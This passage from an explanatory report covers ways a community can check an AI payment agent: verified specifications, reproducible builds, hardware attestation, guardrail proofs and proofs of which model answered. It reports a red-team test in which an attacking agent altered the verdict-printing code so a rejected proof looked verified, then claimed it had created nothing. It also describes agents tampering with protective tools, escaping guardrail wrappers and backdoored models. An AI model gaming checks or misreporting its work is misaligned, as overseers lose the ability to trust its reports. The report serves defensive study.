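| z3 and two other solvers, wherever a checker accepts the certificate | The Isabelle kernel, its code generator and the compilers |
| The last step of Verus's translation into solver queries | The earlier steps of that translation |
| The certificates | The code that reads input files and prints verdicts |
| The agents' code, tests and reports | The specifications and the tools that protect them |

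A person still has to read about 5,100 lines of specifications, compared with about 132,000 lines of Isabelle and Rust that the agents wrote.

Philipp also tested the system by planting defects in it. The verified checker rejected all five fake certificates, but the tools around the checkers had six gaps. For example, the tools stopped an agent from changing a frozen specification in an editor but not with ordinary shell commands. One attacking agent changed the function that prints the verdict so that a rejected proof could appear as verified. It then reported that it had created nothing. After repairs the system stopped every planted defect, but Philipp had designed the repairs for those defects. The protective tools also run under the agents' own user account, so an agent could still change them. The co-operative can avoid this problem by keeping its own copy of the approved theorem on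 a computer that the company can't reach.

Independent review was important too. The formal description of Verus's translation failed four of its six reviews, although the agents' own tool had reported complete success each time. Nearly all the agents used the same model, so the reviewers may have missed some of the same errors as the agents that wrote the description.

Philipp describes a kind of attack that none of the automatic checks would catch, in which a program satisfies its specification but also copies its input somewhere it shouldn't. The co-operative's gate could meet all seven conditions and still email the bank credential to a stranger, because none of them covers email. The board could add a rule that the gate communicates only with the agent, the treasurer and the bank, and have the machine that runs the gate block every other connection.

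## Confirming that the checked code is the code that runs

The volunteer has checked a proof about files on the co-operative's own computer, but the company's server may be running something else. An intruder may have changed the program, or nobody may ever have installed the proven gate. As long as the payments look normal, the board can't tell whether the right program is running.

A chain of five links can close the gap:

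| Link | What it establishes | What the company could do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducible build | This file comes from the proven source | Compile a different source |
| Hash | A short number identifies exactly this file | Swap the file after the check |
| Public append-only log | Everyone sees the same list of released versions | Run a special version for one customer or one night and later deny it |
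| Measured start in a TEE | The hardware hashed the file as it loaded | Have altered software report the hash of the unaltered version |
| Signed report | A genuine processor produced this hash | Type in the right hash by hand |

### From source code to a public record

Two people who compile the same source often get different files. The compiler may write the date or the name of the working folder into the file, and the order in which it combines the parts can depend on the disk. These differences are harmless, but they can hide a harmful one. If the volunteer's file differs from the company's in 3,000 places, one of those differences could come from the leftover line that lets €77,777.77 pass. For a reproducible build, the company names the exact version of every tool and library, replaces the date with a fixed value and puts the parts in a fixed order, and the volunteer compiles the source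 with the same versions and settings.

A rebuild can't catch a fault that both builds share. If the recipe names a compiler that someone has tampered with, the volunteer's file contains the same backdoor as the company's. Proofs about compiled code, like those by Anthropic and Theorem, avoid this problem. The file may also contain far more than the gate, since many TEEs start a complete small operating system with the program inside it. The volunteer then has to rebuild the whole system, and the board has to trust it, although the proof covers only the gate.

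The volunteer then computes a hash of this file too, because the earlier hash covered only the supplied code. For SHA-256, a common hash function, nobody knows a practical way to find a second file with the same hash.

The company also enters the hash in a public log that allows additions but no changes. Web browsers already use logs of this kind to expose wrongly issued website certificates. The log's operator combines the entries in pairs. If there are four entries with hashes h1 to h4, and H is the hash function, the operator computes:

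```
a    = H(h1, h2)
b    = H(h3, h4)
root = H(a, b)
```

The operator signs and publishes the root. To show that the third entry is in the log, the operator sends the volunteer h4 and a. The volunteer computes b from h3 and h4, computes the root from a and b, and compares the result with the published root. Changing or removing any entry would change the root. With a million entries, this proof needs about 20 hashes, because each added level doubles the number of entries the tree can hold. A similar proof shows that today's log still contains everything in yesterday's.

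If the co-operative's software accepts only programs in the log, the company must publish each version's hash before running it. The company could still run a bad version, but the log would keep a permanent record of it, and any customer can ask for the source code behind a listed hash. An operator could still show the co-operative one log and everyone else another, so readers need to compare the log's roots with each other or rely on independent witnesses who sign them. The log is most useful to communities that depend on volunteers elsewhere to rebuild the software, because it lets them confirm that everyone is discussing the same file.

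### One exchange with the gate

The last two links depend on hardware. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) surveys such hardware for AI agents and compares the main types. Intel's SGX protects selected parts of a program. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares real hardware with others. An existing agent is easier to move to a protected virtual machine than to SGX, but the customer then has to trust more software. Nvidia's H100 extends the protection to graphics processors, on which most large models run.

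The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes many of the internet's technical standards. The IETF's *RFC 9334* describes remote attestation as an exchange between several roles, which the co-operative could fill as follows:

| Role | In the co-operative's case |
|---|---|
| Attester | The company's machine, with the gate running in its TEE |
| Evidence | The signed report from that machine |
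| Verifier | A program on the volunteer's laptop |
| Endorser | The chip maker, which vouches for the machine's signing key |
| Reference Value Provider | The volunteer, who supplies the expected measurement |
| Attestation Result | Accept or reject |
| Relying Party | The co-operative, which decides whether to hand over the bank credential |

The co-operative should withhold the bank credential from a machine until the Verifier accepts the report, so that a machine that fails the check can't pay anyone. The architecture's examples include a stricter arrangement, in which the bank refuses to deal with a system not known to be in a good state.

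The exchange takes eight steps:

1. The co-operative's software picks a fresh random number, n, and sends it to the gate.
2. Inside the TEE, the gate has created a pair of keys for the encrypted connection. The private key never leaves the TEE. The gate computes d = H(n, k), where k is the public key, and asks the processor for a report that includes d.
3. The processor adds the measurement, m, and its firmware version, signs the report, and the gate sends it back.
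4. The Verifier checks the signature and follows the chain of certificates from the signing key to the maker's root certificate, which the volunteer downloaded from the maker beforehand.
5. It rejects the report if the firmware is too old or if debugging is on, since debugging can let the machine's operator read the protected memory.
6. It compares m with the measurement the volunteer computed from the rebuilt file.
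7. It computes d again, from the n it sent and the public key that the connection is actually using, and compares the result with the d in the report.
8. If every check passes, the co-operative sends the bank credential over that connection.

The random number stops the company from replaying a report it saved before it changed the gate. The key stops the company from running the right gate in a TEE, forwarding its genuine report, and handling the payments on an ordinary server. If the ordinary server uses its own key, d doesn't match. If it presents the gate's key, it can't read what the co-operative sends, because it lacks the private half of that key.

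To check the firmware, the volunteer needs a minimum version from the maker. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026), a notice about one security flaw, lists minimums for four families of server processors. For the EPYC 9004 series, the value in the report must be at least 1C in hexadecimal (28 in decimal), so a report with the value 27 should fail even if its signature is valid.

Few communities could write this software themselves. According to a draft standard for describing the expected measurements, summarised in Potaroo's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts*, it is unrealistic to expect every Relying Party to appraise the evidence, so a separate Verifier usually does it. The co-operative then has to trust whoever runs the Verifier, and gains nothing if that is the company it wants to check.

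### A working example: Proof-of-Guardrail

Jin, Duan and colleagues at the company Sahara AI and the University of Southern California built this kind of check for AI agents in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026). A guardrail is software that inspects an agent's inputs, tool use or answers and can block them. Developers may falsely claim to run one, and customers can't check because developers keep their agents private. The method is meant to let a developer prove, without revealing the agent, that the guardrail ran.

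Their solution loads the software in two stages. The TEE first loads and measures the wrapper, an open-source program that contains the guardrail and handles all of the agent's input and output. The wrapper then loads the developer's private agent, which the measurement does not include. For each answer, the TEE signs a report containing the measurement and a hash of the user's input and the answer. The user can check the report offline with only the wrapper's source code, the input, the answer and the platform's public key.

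The researchers tested the system with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, and ran it in Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's version of a TEE. Inside the enclave, the agent could reach a language model only through a small relay that applied the guardrail to every message and tool call. They tried two guardrails, Meta's Llama Guard 3 for harmful content and the open-source tool Loki for factual errors. They also changed a line of the guardrail's code 10 times, a byte of the report 100 times and the answer 100 times. Verification caught all 210 changes. This shows that the checks work as intended, but it doesn't test them against a determined attacker.

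| Step | Without the TEE | With the TEE | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 check | 421 ms | 547 ms | 29.7% |
| Answer in the same test | 2,050 ms | 2,828 ms | 38.0% |
| Loki fact check | 15,964 ms | 20,408 ms | 27.8% |
| Answer in the same test | 1,930 ms | 2,408 ms | 24.8% |
| Creating the report | — | 98 ms | — |
| Verifying the report | — | 5 ms | — |

Jin and colleagues give the average delay as 34%, which matches the average of the first two rows, but the average of all four rows is 30%. The times varied widely from one run to the next, so the differences between rows may not mean much. The co-operative handles only sixty invoices a month, so it wouldn't notice a delay of one second, or even five.

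The cost is more noticeable. The enclave needs its whole software system in memory, so the researchers rented a machine for $0.192 an hour instead of one for $0.0104. The larger machine costs about $1,680 to run all year, and the smaller one about $90. The difference is several times the €300 a year that the proof itself is worth to the co-operative. But the gate doesn't have to run all the time. If the agent pays invoices for one hour each working day, the larger machine costs about $50 a year.

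Jin and colleagues stress that proving a guardrail ran doesn't prove safety. In their own test, Llama Guard 3 caught only 54% of the unsafe content, and 59% of its alarms were correct. The guardrail must also be public for users to verify it, so a malicious developer can study it and find ways around it. In their example, a financial news agent gets past its guardrail and gives misleading advice, along with a valid proof that the guardrail ran.

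They also warn that the private agent might escape the wrapper, for instance by running commands inside the enclave. As a defence, they suggest letting the developer load only text prompts, not executable code, after the measurement. Most users can't judge a guardrail's quality from its code, so the researchers want communities to agree on which guardrails and wrappers are good enough to require.

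Two details of the experiment limit the proof further. The agent's model (GPT-5.1) and Llama Guard 3 ran on outside services, so the report shows which services the wrapper called, but the user has to trust those services to run the right models. In the version that answers chat users, the report also leaves out the user's question, so the user can confirm that an answer passed through the guardrail but not which question it answered. For the same reason, each of the co-operative's reports should include the invoice as well as the payment.

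The co-operative could put its gate where the guardrail is. The company would keep its prompts and other methods private, and the board would receive evidence that every payment was checked against the seven conditions. The gate is harder to manipulate than Llama Guard because it applies fixed rules to a few values, so the wording of an invoice cannot raise the limit.

### What a genuine report leaves open

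A TEE doesn't check whether the code it runs is good. Forough and colleagues point out that the hardware will still produce a valid report if someone put a backdoor in a program or trained a model on poisoned data before the measurement. It will also produce a valid report for a gate that meets its specification but emails the bank credential to a stranger. The measurement only identifies the code, so the co-operative still has to judge whether that code is safe.

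Even correct code can depend on settings it loads later. If the gate reads the approved list, the limit and the cap from a settings file after it starts, the measurement is the same whether the limit is €5,000 or €500,000. The company can fix this by building the settings into the measured file. Alternatively, the gate can include a hash of the settings in d, and the Verifier can compare it with the hash of the board's version.

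The rest of the agent changes even more often. An IETF draft on joining attestation to encrypted connections notes that developers can change an agent's model, tools or prompt without changing the measured program, and usually do so more often than the underlying platform changes. The co-operative can accept this as long as nothing the company loads later can alter the gate or reach the bank without going through it.

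The gate's saved data is another weak point. Forough and colleagues warn that with many TEEs, the operator can restore an older copy of a program's data and the report will still look correct. Suppose the gate has paid €30,000 of invoices by the 20th, and the company then restores a backup from the first of the month. The restored history doesn't include those invoices, so the gate will pay them a second time. The month's payments come to €60,000, which is €20,000 over the cap and empties the account. This could happen by accident after a crash. To prevent it, the co-operative's own computer can store the hash of the latest history, and the gate can be programmed to start only from the history that matches. A gate that runs for only an hour a day needs this check every morning when it restarts.

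The TEE also cannot stop the machine's operator from switching it off or slowing it down, so the co-operative still needs another way to pay an urgent bill. The TEE does not hide everything from the operator either. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) describes research by the University of California San Diego, the German research centre CISPA and Google in which a malicious cloud host inferred sensitive data from protected virtual machines. Intel says programmers can prevent this by following its guidelines for software inside the TEE. A community that wants to keep payment details secret from the host would therefore have to check that the software follows those guidelines.

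Old firmware can make an attestation report untrustworthy. In April 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed Fabricked, a flaw in AMD's SEV-SNP. According to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*, it allowed a malicious cloud host to read and change protected memory and to forge attestation reports. The attack worked every time and required no physical access to the machine. AMD had released fixes for its main server processors in November and December 2025.

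The fifth step of the exchange is needed because a host can keep the flaw by not installing the fix. AMD derives the key that signs a report partly from the firmware version. A machine with the old firmware therefore can't produce a valid signature for the new version, and the co-operative can reject its forged reports. But the volunteer has to keep the minimum version up to date, or the check will accept machines with known flaws.

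### The physical attacks of 2025

Installing the latest firmware doesn't protect against an attacker with physical access to the hardware. University researchers published three such attacks in September and October 2025. Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham developed one of them, Battering RAM, and KU Leuven published its cost and effects. The figures for the other two, by researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue, come from SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* and *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD*.

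| Attack | Equipment | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Under €50 | Extracted sensitive data protected by Intel's SGX and AMD's SEV |
| WireTap | Under $1,000 | Extracted the attestation key of an Intel SGX machine within 45 minutes |
| TEE.fail | Under $1,000 | Extracted keys from Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, which also undermined Nvidia's protection for graphics processors |

A stolen attestation key does more damage than one stolen document, because whoever holds the key can sign a report that names any program. In the WireTap research, forged reports from one machine were enough to decrypt contract data across two blockchain networks, Phala and Secret. According to the researchers' statement in The Hacker News (2025), some of the keys taken with TEE.fail came from fully updated machines in trusted status. A Verifier that checks only the certificates and the firmware would accept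 reports signed with those keys.

Intel and AMD don't regard these attacks as faults in their products. In response to Battering RAM and WireTap, Intel wrote that its memory encryption was never meant to stop attackers with physical access and that it didn't plan to list either attack in the public register of vulnerabilities. It said an additional protection in its newer processors can help against attacks like Battering RAM. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) takes the same position on the later attack of that name. AMD also calls physical attacks out of scope, and its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) confirms that the company plans no fix for TEE.fail.

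Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objects that physical access is the threat these products are supposed to guard against. He has a point, because customers buy this protection so that they don't have to trust whoever runs the machine. But the makers' exclusion of physical attacks matters less if the people with physical access have no reason to cheat the customer.

How far the co-operative can trust the report therefore depends heavily on where the server is. If it is in the company's own office, the report is weak evidence, because the company has access and a possible motive, and the equipment for the attack costs under $1,000 while the account holds €60,000. If the company rents the machine from a large cloud provider, the company's staff can't open the case. The remaining suspects are people who can, such as the data centre's maintenance workers or a government.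 KU Leuven mentions both, and adds that the attack leaves no trace.

The co-operative also needs evidence that the report comes from the provider's machine. Otherwise the company could extract a key from a server in its office and use it to sign a report that seems to come from the cloud. Intel says that machine owners can show which machines they control by identifying the certificates they hold, and it advises customers to find out how well a machine is physically protected. The Verifier should therefore accept reports only from machines on the provider's list. Nitro Enclaves are simpler because Amazon signs the reports and guards the building, but the co-operative then depends on Amazon for both.

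### What was in use by late 2026

Hardware protection for data, generally called confidential computing, is already common. Slashdot's *Intel and AMD Trusted Enclaves, a Foundation For Network Security*, quoting the magazine Ars Technica, reports that services including Signal and WhatsApp use it to protect secrets in the cloud, and that all major cloud providers recommend it. Forough and colleagues cite a 2025 survey of more than 600 IT leaders, in which 18% said their organisations used it in production and another 57% were testing it. They also cite measurements in which protecting a model on a graphics processor reduced its output by only 4–8%, so speed is no longer a strong objection.

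These figures cover all kinds of software, and few of the systems involved give an outsider evidence about an agent's actions. Most of the work for agents is still experimental. Proof-of-Guardrail has public code and a working demonstration on the messaging service Telegram. Omega, which Forough and colleagues call one of the more complete systems, runs agents on protected AMD and Nvidia hardware and checks a written policy before every tool call, much as the co-operative's gate checks payments. Omega's evaluation found that without such hardware checks, an attacker could easily impersonate the tools an agent connects to. The survey concludes that several of the hardware components are mature enough for particular uses, but no widely established system yet combines them for agents from end to end.

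Khandavilli (2026), a Microsoft product manager, gave a similar account in a June 2026 conference talk about an agent that approves payments, which is almost the co-operative's own case. He said that agents can prove who they are but not what code they ran. He listed four gaps: an identity for the agent based on hardware, payment rules that the hardware measures along with the code, evidence that different parties can read, and recognition of that evidence between cloud providers. By his account, some have solutions now and others need the industry to agree on common methods. Microsoft sells confidential computing, so he had a reason to present it as the answer but little reason to exaggerate what is missing.

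The IETF has finished the general standards for remote attestation. *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats)*, the working group's list of documents, includes *RFC 9334* and several supporting standards from 2025. One of them covers how to label attestation tokens, a common format for reports. None of the finished documents specifies what a report about an AI agent should contain.

Several Internet-Drafts propose answers. Anyone can submit a draft, and it expires after six months unless the author renews it, so being listed doesn't mean the IETF has approved it. *Composing Application-Layer Action Evidence with Remote Attestation Procedures* (Sokolov, 2026) proposes signed records of each action an agent takes, who authorised it and what happened, linked to the hardware's report. This would suit the co-operative, because the board cares more about what the agent paid than about which code was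 in memory. *The Prove-Transform-Verify (PTV) Protocol for Attested Agent Identity* (Damodaran, 2026) proposes that an agent prove it is running an authorised model and policy without revealing sensitive data. The IETF lists that draft only as existing.

The most detailed proposal is *Entity Attestation Token (EAT) Profile for Autonomous AI Agents* (Messous, 2026), by an engineer at Huawei. It would add fields for a hash of the model, a hash of the rules for its inputs and a list of the services the agent may call. With a common format like this, one Verifier could check agents from many suppliers. Until such a format exists, the co-operative's volunteer has to adapt the Verifier to each company's reports.

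The proposed hash would work if the company holds the model's file, but a company that rents its model from another firm has no file to hash. In that case, Messous suggests that the report name the model and that the Verifier check the name against a statement from that firm. The co-operative would then have the firm's word that the named model is the one in use.

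## Confirming which model produced an answer

A model provider could save money by running a cheaper model than the one customers are renting, and the replies would probably still look competent. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists ways to do this: using a smaller model, rounding the weights more coarsely, skipping layers, dropping earlier parts of a conversation, or returning a stored answer to a similar request. If the provider does this only occasionally, customers can't tell from the text alone.

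A signature on the reply, like one on code, shows only who sent it. AntSeed, which is building a peer-to-peer market for access to models, cites an audit of unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models. The audit found differences in usefulness, safety and the results of identity tests. AntSeed has a commercial interest in the problem, but resellers can also profit by charging for an expensive model and running a cheap one.

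The model's identity matters when a community relies on earlier evidence about that model. Suppose the board tried the agent on old invoices before signing the contract, and the agent caught 19 of 20 planted forgeries. If the firm then switches models, the board no longer knows how many forgeries the agent will catch. Identity matters much less when the community can check the output directly. The gate applies the same seven conditions whichever model proposes a payment. Similarly, a town clerk who rewrites every draft letter has little reason to ask which model wrote the draft.

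### Four ways to find out

| Method | What it establishes | Cost to the provider | Cost to the user | Can the weights stay secret? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running an open model oneself | The user chose the file and ran it | None | A suitable machine and someone to look after it | No, they are public |
| Statistical or spot checks | A very different model would probably have failed | Usually small | Small, but the checker often needs the weights | Usually not |
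| Attested hardware | The machine loaded the named file, if its makers and guards are honest | A few per cent of speed | Keeping a Verifier up to date | Yes |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The committed model produced the checked text | Roughly 70 to 95 times the computing | Seconds of computing and a large download per reply | Yes |

Running an open model may be affordable. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) used a graphics processor that rents for $2.50 an hour. His software took 1.86 seconds to read about 4,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that models process) and write 16 more with Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with about 32 billion parameters. At that speed, sixty invoices would take about two minutes. Renting the machine for an hour a week would cost about $130 a year. Somebody would still have to set it up, and the open model would have to read invoices well enough.

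Most customers of a closed model currently get weaker evidence than any of the four methods provides. According to *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, a blog post by the company noze, the proof available in production is the log, which is the provider's own record. On Amazon's model service, Bedrock, logging is off until the customer turns it on.

### Checking a multiplication without repeating it

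A language model spends most of its computing time multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. In a typical step, matrix A holds numbers computed from the text, matrix B holds some of the model's weights, and the provider claims that their product is C. If the user checked these claims by repeating the multiplications, it would take as much work as running the model.

The computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds described a cheaper check in 1977. The user picks a random list of numbers, r, multiplies both sides of the claim by it, and compares A(Br) with Cr. Here is a false claim in which the last entry of C should be 50:

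```
A = | 1  2 |     B = | 5  6 |     claimed C = | 19  22 |
    | 3  4 |         | 7  8 |                 | 43  51 |

r     = (1, 1)
Br    = (5 + 6, 7 + 8)                  = (11, 15)
A(Br) = (1·11 + 2·15, 3·11 + 4·15)      = (41, 93)
Cr    = (19 + 22, 43 + 51)              = (41, 94)
```

The results differ, so the claim is false. With r = (1, 0), both sides would be (19, 43), and the user would miss the error because the zero cancels the second column of C. If each entry of r is 0 or 1 at random, the check misses this error half the time. The chance that twenty independent checks all miss it is about one in a million.

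Choosing the entries of r from a larger set is more efficient. If C is wrong, at least one row of C − AB contains a nonzero number. Once the user has chosen the other entries of r, at most one value of the entry that multiplies this number can make the errors in that row cancel. With q possible values, the chance of missing a false claim is therefore at most 1/q. Solberg's system calculates with remainders after division by a prime of about 2.1 billion. If the user chooses from all of those remainders, one check would have at most about a one in two billion chance of missing a false claim.

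Multiplying two n-by-n matrices by the ordinary method takes n³ multiplications, and checking the product takes 3n². In the small example, where n = 2, the check takes more work, with 12 multiplications instead of 8. At n = 3,000, the check takes 27 million multiplications instead of 27 billion.

The provider must commit to C before it learns r. If it knew that r would be (1, 0), it could put any numbers in the second column.

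### From one multiplication to a whole model

Freivalds' check still requires the user to read every weight in B, and the firm wants to keep the weights secret. Two more tools solve this problem.

The firm commits to a model by publishing a short fingerprint of all its weights before serving anyone. This fingerprint can be the root of a hash tree like the one in the public log.

With a sum-check proof, the user can check a long sum without seeing its terms. The top-left entry of C is the sum 1·5 + 2·7 = 19. Draw one straight line through the two numbers from A, so that a(0) = 1 and a(1) = 2, and another through the two weights from B, so that b(0) = 5 and b(1) = 7. Then multiply the lines:

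```
a(x) = 1 + x
b(x) = 5 + 2x
g(x) = a(x) · b(x) = 5 + 7x + 2x²
```

The claim is now that g(0) + g(1) = 19. The provider sends the three coefficients of g, and the user confirms that 5 + 14 = 19. The user then picks a random x, say 10, calculates g(10) = 275, and checks that it equals a(10) · b(10) = 11 · 25. A provider that claimed a sum of 20 would have to send a different quadratic, and two different quadratics agree for at most two values of x. With Solberg's prime, the false claim would pass this check about once in a billion tries.

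A longer sum needs more variables, one for each binary digit of a term's position. In each round, the user sets one variable to a random value, which halves the number of terms left. A sum of a billion terms therefore takes only 30 rounds.

At the end, the user needs one number that depends on the weights, b(10) = 25. The provider supplies it with a proof that it matches the published fingerprint. The other number, a(10), depends on the previous layer's output, so the provider proves that layer in the same way. The proof works backwards through the model until it reaches the prompt, which the user already has. For steps that aren't sums, such as rounding, the provider proves that each pair of input and output appears in a public table.

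The user doesn't have to be online while the provider produces the proof. The provider calculates each "random" number from a hash of everything it has committed to so far, so it can't choose its messages to suit the numbers. Anyone can repeat the hashes and check the finished proof later.

Numbers such as b(10) still reveal a little about the weights. Solberg estimates that about 19,000 proofs from his system would reveal a closed model's weights completely, so he recommends the system for open models. A zero-knowledge proof prevents the leak by mixing in random values that hide the weights but leave the checks valid.

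These proofs need one exact answer, but ordinary model software rounds after each calculation, so its result can depend on the order of the additions and on how many requests the machine handles at once. The provider therefore has to convert the model to whole-number arithmetic and serve that version. In Solberg's conversion of Qwen2.5-32B, the converted model's preferred next token matched the original's 86.3% of the time. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell only from 83.2% to 81.8%.

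### FlashProve

Anthropic published the open-source prototype FlashProve on 2 November 2026. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* names EPFL, MIT and StarkWare as collaborators. The researchers tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta with 400 billion parameters, of which about 17 billion are active for each token. The table compares FlashProve with Sable and DeepProve. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) describes its system as the first efficient one to verify every generated token of a reply.

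| | FlashProve | Sable | DeepProve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 4 Maverick | Qwen2.5-32B | GPT-2 and Gemma 3 |
| Proving speed | About 110 tokens a second on one H100 | About 44 tokens a second on one RTX PRO 6000 | 174 and 86 tokens a minute |
| Proof size | 18.78 MB for 1,024 tokens | About 141 MB for 4,096 tokens | — |
| Time to check | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads | 19 seconds on one core | 1 to 3.7 seconds |
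| Text covered | One token by default | The whole reply | The whole reply |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No | Yes |

The systems' speeds show how quickly the field has moved, although they aren't directly comparable because the systems ran different models on different machines. *TopLoc* (2025) estimated that an earlier cryptographic scheme would need about 23 days to prove a 2,000-token reply and 18 days to check it. According to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), an earlier system called VerInf took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with Llama 4 Maverick. At its average speed, FlashProve proves 1,000 tokens in about nine seconds. A customer would wait longer, because FlashProve reached this speed by proving 24 requests together, which took 223 seconds.

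Per GPU, FlashProve takes about 72 times as long as vLLM, a common program for serving models, takes to read the same text, and about 94 times as long at the heaviest load tested. Generating text usually takes more computing per token than reading it, so the multiple would probably be lower for a long reply. The firm also needs 39 minutes to prepare each model, after which it can prove about 16 million requests.

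Anthropic warns that the paper, the protocol in Lean and the running code may not match. The researchers proved in Lean that the protocol is sound (a false claim has almost no chance of passing) and that the protocol hides the model's weights. FlashProve includes a slow checker written in Lean and a fast one in C++ for daily use. The two agreed on every test proof, but neither the C++ code nor the program that generates the proofs has been formally verified. Someone still has to read the Lean statements and confirm that they describe the intended protocol.

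Infobae reports that FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens at a time and works only with mixture-of-experts models, which use a fraction of their parameters for each token. It hides the weights but not the model's design, and the time it takes to produce a proof might leak information about the weights. Ticong's *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* describes the code as an unmaintained research artefact with no announced use in Anthropic's commercial services.

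By default, FlashProve proves only that one token of a reply was the converted model's top choice after the preceding text. Proving this for every token took no measurable extra time, but replies generated with conventional arithmetic fail the strict version of that test. None of 192 such replies from Llama 4 Maverick matched the converted model's top choice at every token. Solberg cites a test in which the conventional and converted versions preferred different tokens at 6.8% of positions. If such differences were independent, a 100-token reply would match completely less than once in a thousand times. FlashProve has a looser setting that tolerates differences, but a proof then shows only that the reply falls within the chosen limits, not how the provider generated it.

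### Cheaper checks and what they assume

A busy service can't use 72 times its normal computing on every reply. Schemes that need less computing check only part of the work, or compare it approximately, and each relies on an assumption that a full proof doesn't need.

With *TOPLOC*, the provider stores a compact record of the model's internal values, 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. Anyone with the weights can recalculate the values and compare them with the record, which takes much less time than generating the reply. The check made no mistakes in the researchers' own tests with altered models, prompts and precision. Song objects that customers of a closed model can't run the check themselves because they have neither the weights nor the provider's hidden instructions.

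In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026), the provider commits to every internal value of a run and then reveals a few. The checker recalculates a random output from the values that feed into it, then picks one of those values at random and repeats the step, layer by layer, back to the input. Checking isolated values worked badly because two models' values tended to differ only in the later layers. The provider's extra work takes milliseconds instead of minutes.

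The guarantee is also weaker. The scheme is meant to catch a provider that uses a substantially different model, and the researchers have shown in experiments, but not proved, that it resists cleverer tampering. The scheme also reveals some of the model's internal values. The researchers recommend it for settings with many repeated queries, or where providers face a penalty if caught.

*Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that hides test tokens in the user's prompt. The user knows in advance how the right model scores these tokens and compares those scores with the provider's. In the paper's tests, different runs of the same model differed by at most 10.9 on the paper's scale, while one extra training step made a difference of at least 471. The test tokens don't affect the answer to the user's real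 question.

This method works only if the provider can't tell which tokens are the test. Hiding them requires encryption that lets the provider run a model on text it can't read, and running a model this way is slow. The weights must also be public, and a trusted party has to calculate the expected scores. A provider can still skip part of the prompt and hope that the skipped part contains no test tokens. If a prompt has 100 real tokens and three test tokens, a provider that leaves out one token at random passes about 97% of the time, though it saves very little work.

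In *FlashProve-Next*, Song, an independent researcher, proposes to keep the weights secret and leave the serving software unchanged. The provider commits to its calculations and then proves that randomly chosen blocks of them are correct, allowing for normal rounding. If a share s of the work is bad, the chance that k random blocks miss it is (1 − s)^k. At the default threshold of one half, 105 blocks miss it with probability 1 in 2^105, which is low enough to protect against a provider that repeatedly tries different random numbers.

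Under the default, a provider could also skip just under half of the work on every reply and still pass. Lowering the threshold to 10% takes 691 blocks and about 6.6 times as much computation for the proof. Song argues that common ways to cheat, such as sending a request to a smaller model, affect nearly all the work and would be caught. The evidence is still thin. In one of Song's tests, a proof for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds on a GPU, and part of the argument that the faster version hides the weights is unfinished.

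### What proof would add to the co-operative's bill

Suppose each of the sixty monthly invoices takes one request of 1,024 tokens, the most FlashProve can handle, and an H100 rents for €3 an hour. A proof then takes 9.3 seconds on the H100 and costs less than one cent. The table compares proving all 720 replies in a year with proving a random 1% of them, assuming each proof covers the whole reply.

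| | Every reply | A random 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Proofs a year | 720 | About 7 |
| Computing with FlashProve | €5.60 a year | €0.06 a year |
| Computing with Sable, at 4,096 tokens per request | $46 a year | $0.46 a year |
| Data to download with FlashProve | 13.5 GB a year | 0.14 GB a year |
| Chance of catching a provider that replaces the model for every reply | 100% at the first reply | 45% within a month, 99.9% within a year |
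| Chance of catching one that does so for a tenth of replies | Practically 100% within a year | 51% within a year |
| Chance of catching one chosen reply | 100% | 1% |

The co-operative could easily afford the computing. One day of a programmer's time to connect the software would cost over a hundred times as much as a year of FlashProve proofs. But if the firm that runs the model spends €1 million a month on ordinary serving, proving every reply at 72 times that cost would add €72 million. Proving even a random 1% of replies would add €720,000, so the firm is unlikely to offer proofs to all its customers at current prices.

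Checking a random 1% of replies is enough to catch a firm that routinely saves money by using a cheaper model. It offers almost no protection against an intruder who alters a single reply to get a forged invoice paid. To catch the intruder, the co-operative needs a proof of every reply. Otherwise, it can accept the risk because the gate limits the loss.

Random checks work only if the firm can't predict which replies the co-operative will check. The firm should therefore commit to each reply before the co-operative chooses, and the contract should count a missing proof as a failed one. A fine makes rare checks more effective. If the firm saves five cents by replacing the model for one reply, a 1% chance of a fine removes the incentive once the fine exceeds €5.

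The co-operative also needs the complete prompt and a trustworthy source for the model's fingerprint, neither of which the mathematics supplies. Ticong points out that a fingerprint obtained only from the service under scrutiny isn't independent evidence of which model it belongs to. Anyone can recalculate Sable's fingerprint for an open model from its public weights, but for a closed model the board depends on the model's maker or an outside evaluator. The board needs the complete prompt because a FlashProve proof is about a particular question and its answer. The company that built the agent may treat its instructions to the model as a trade secret, and Song's design allows for hidden instructions by including them in the commitment.

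Ticong notes that accuracy, safety and suitability for a task all need separate evaluation. In the board's trial, the agent missed one forgery in twenty. A valid proof shows that the same model is still reading the invoices, so the board should expect it to keep missing forgeries at about that rate.

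## Limiting the part of an agent that cannot be proved

The board can't stop the model from missing some forgeries, but it can limit what each mistake costs. The model proposes payments, and a small, verifiable program approves or blocks them.

### Why good conduct has no specification

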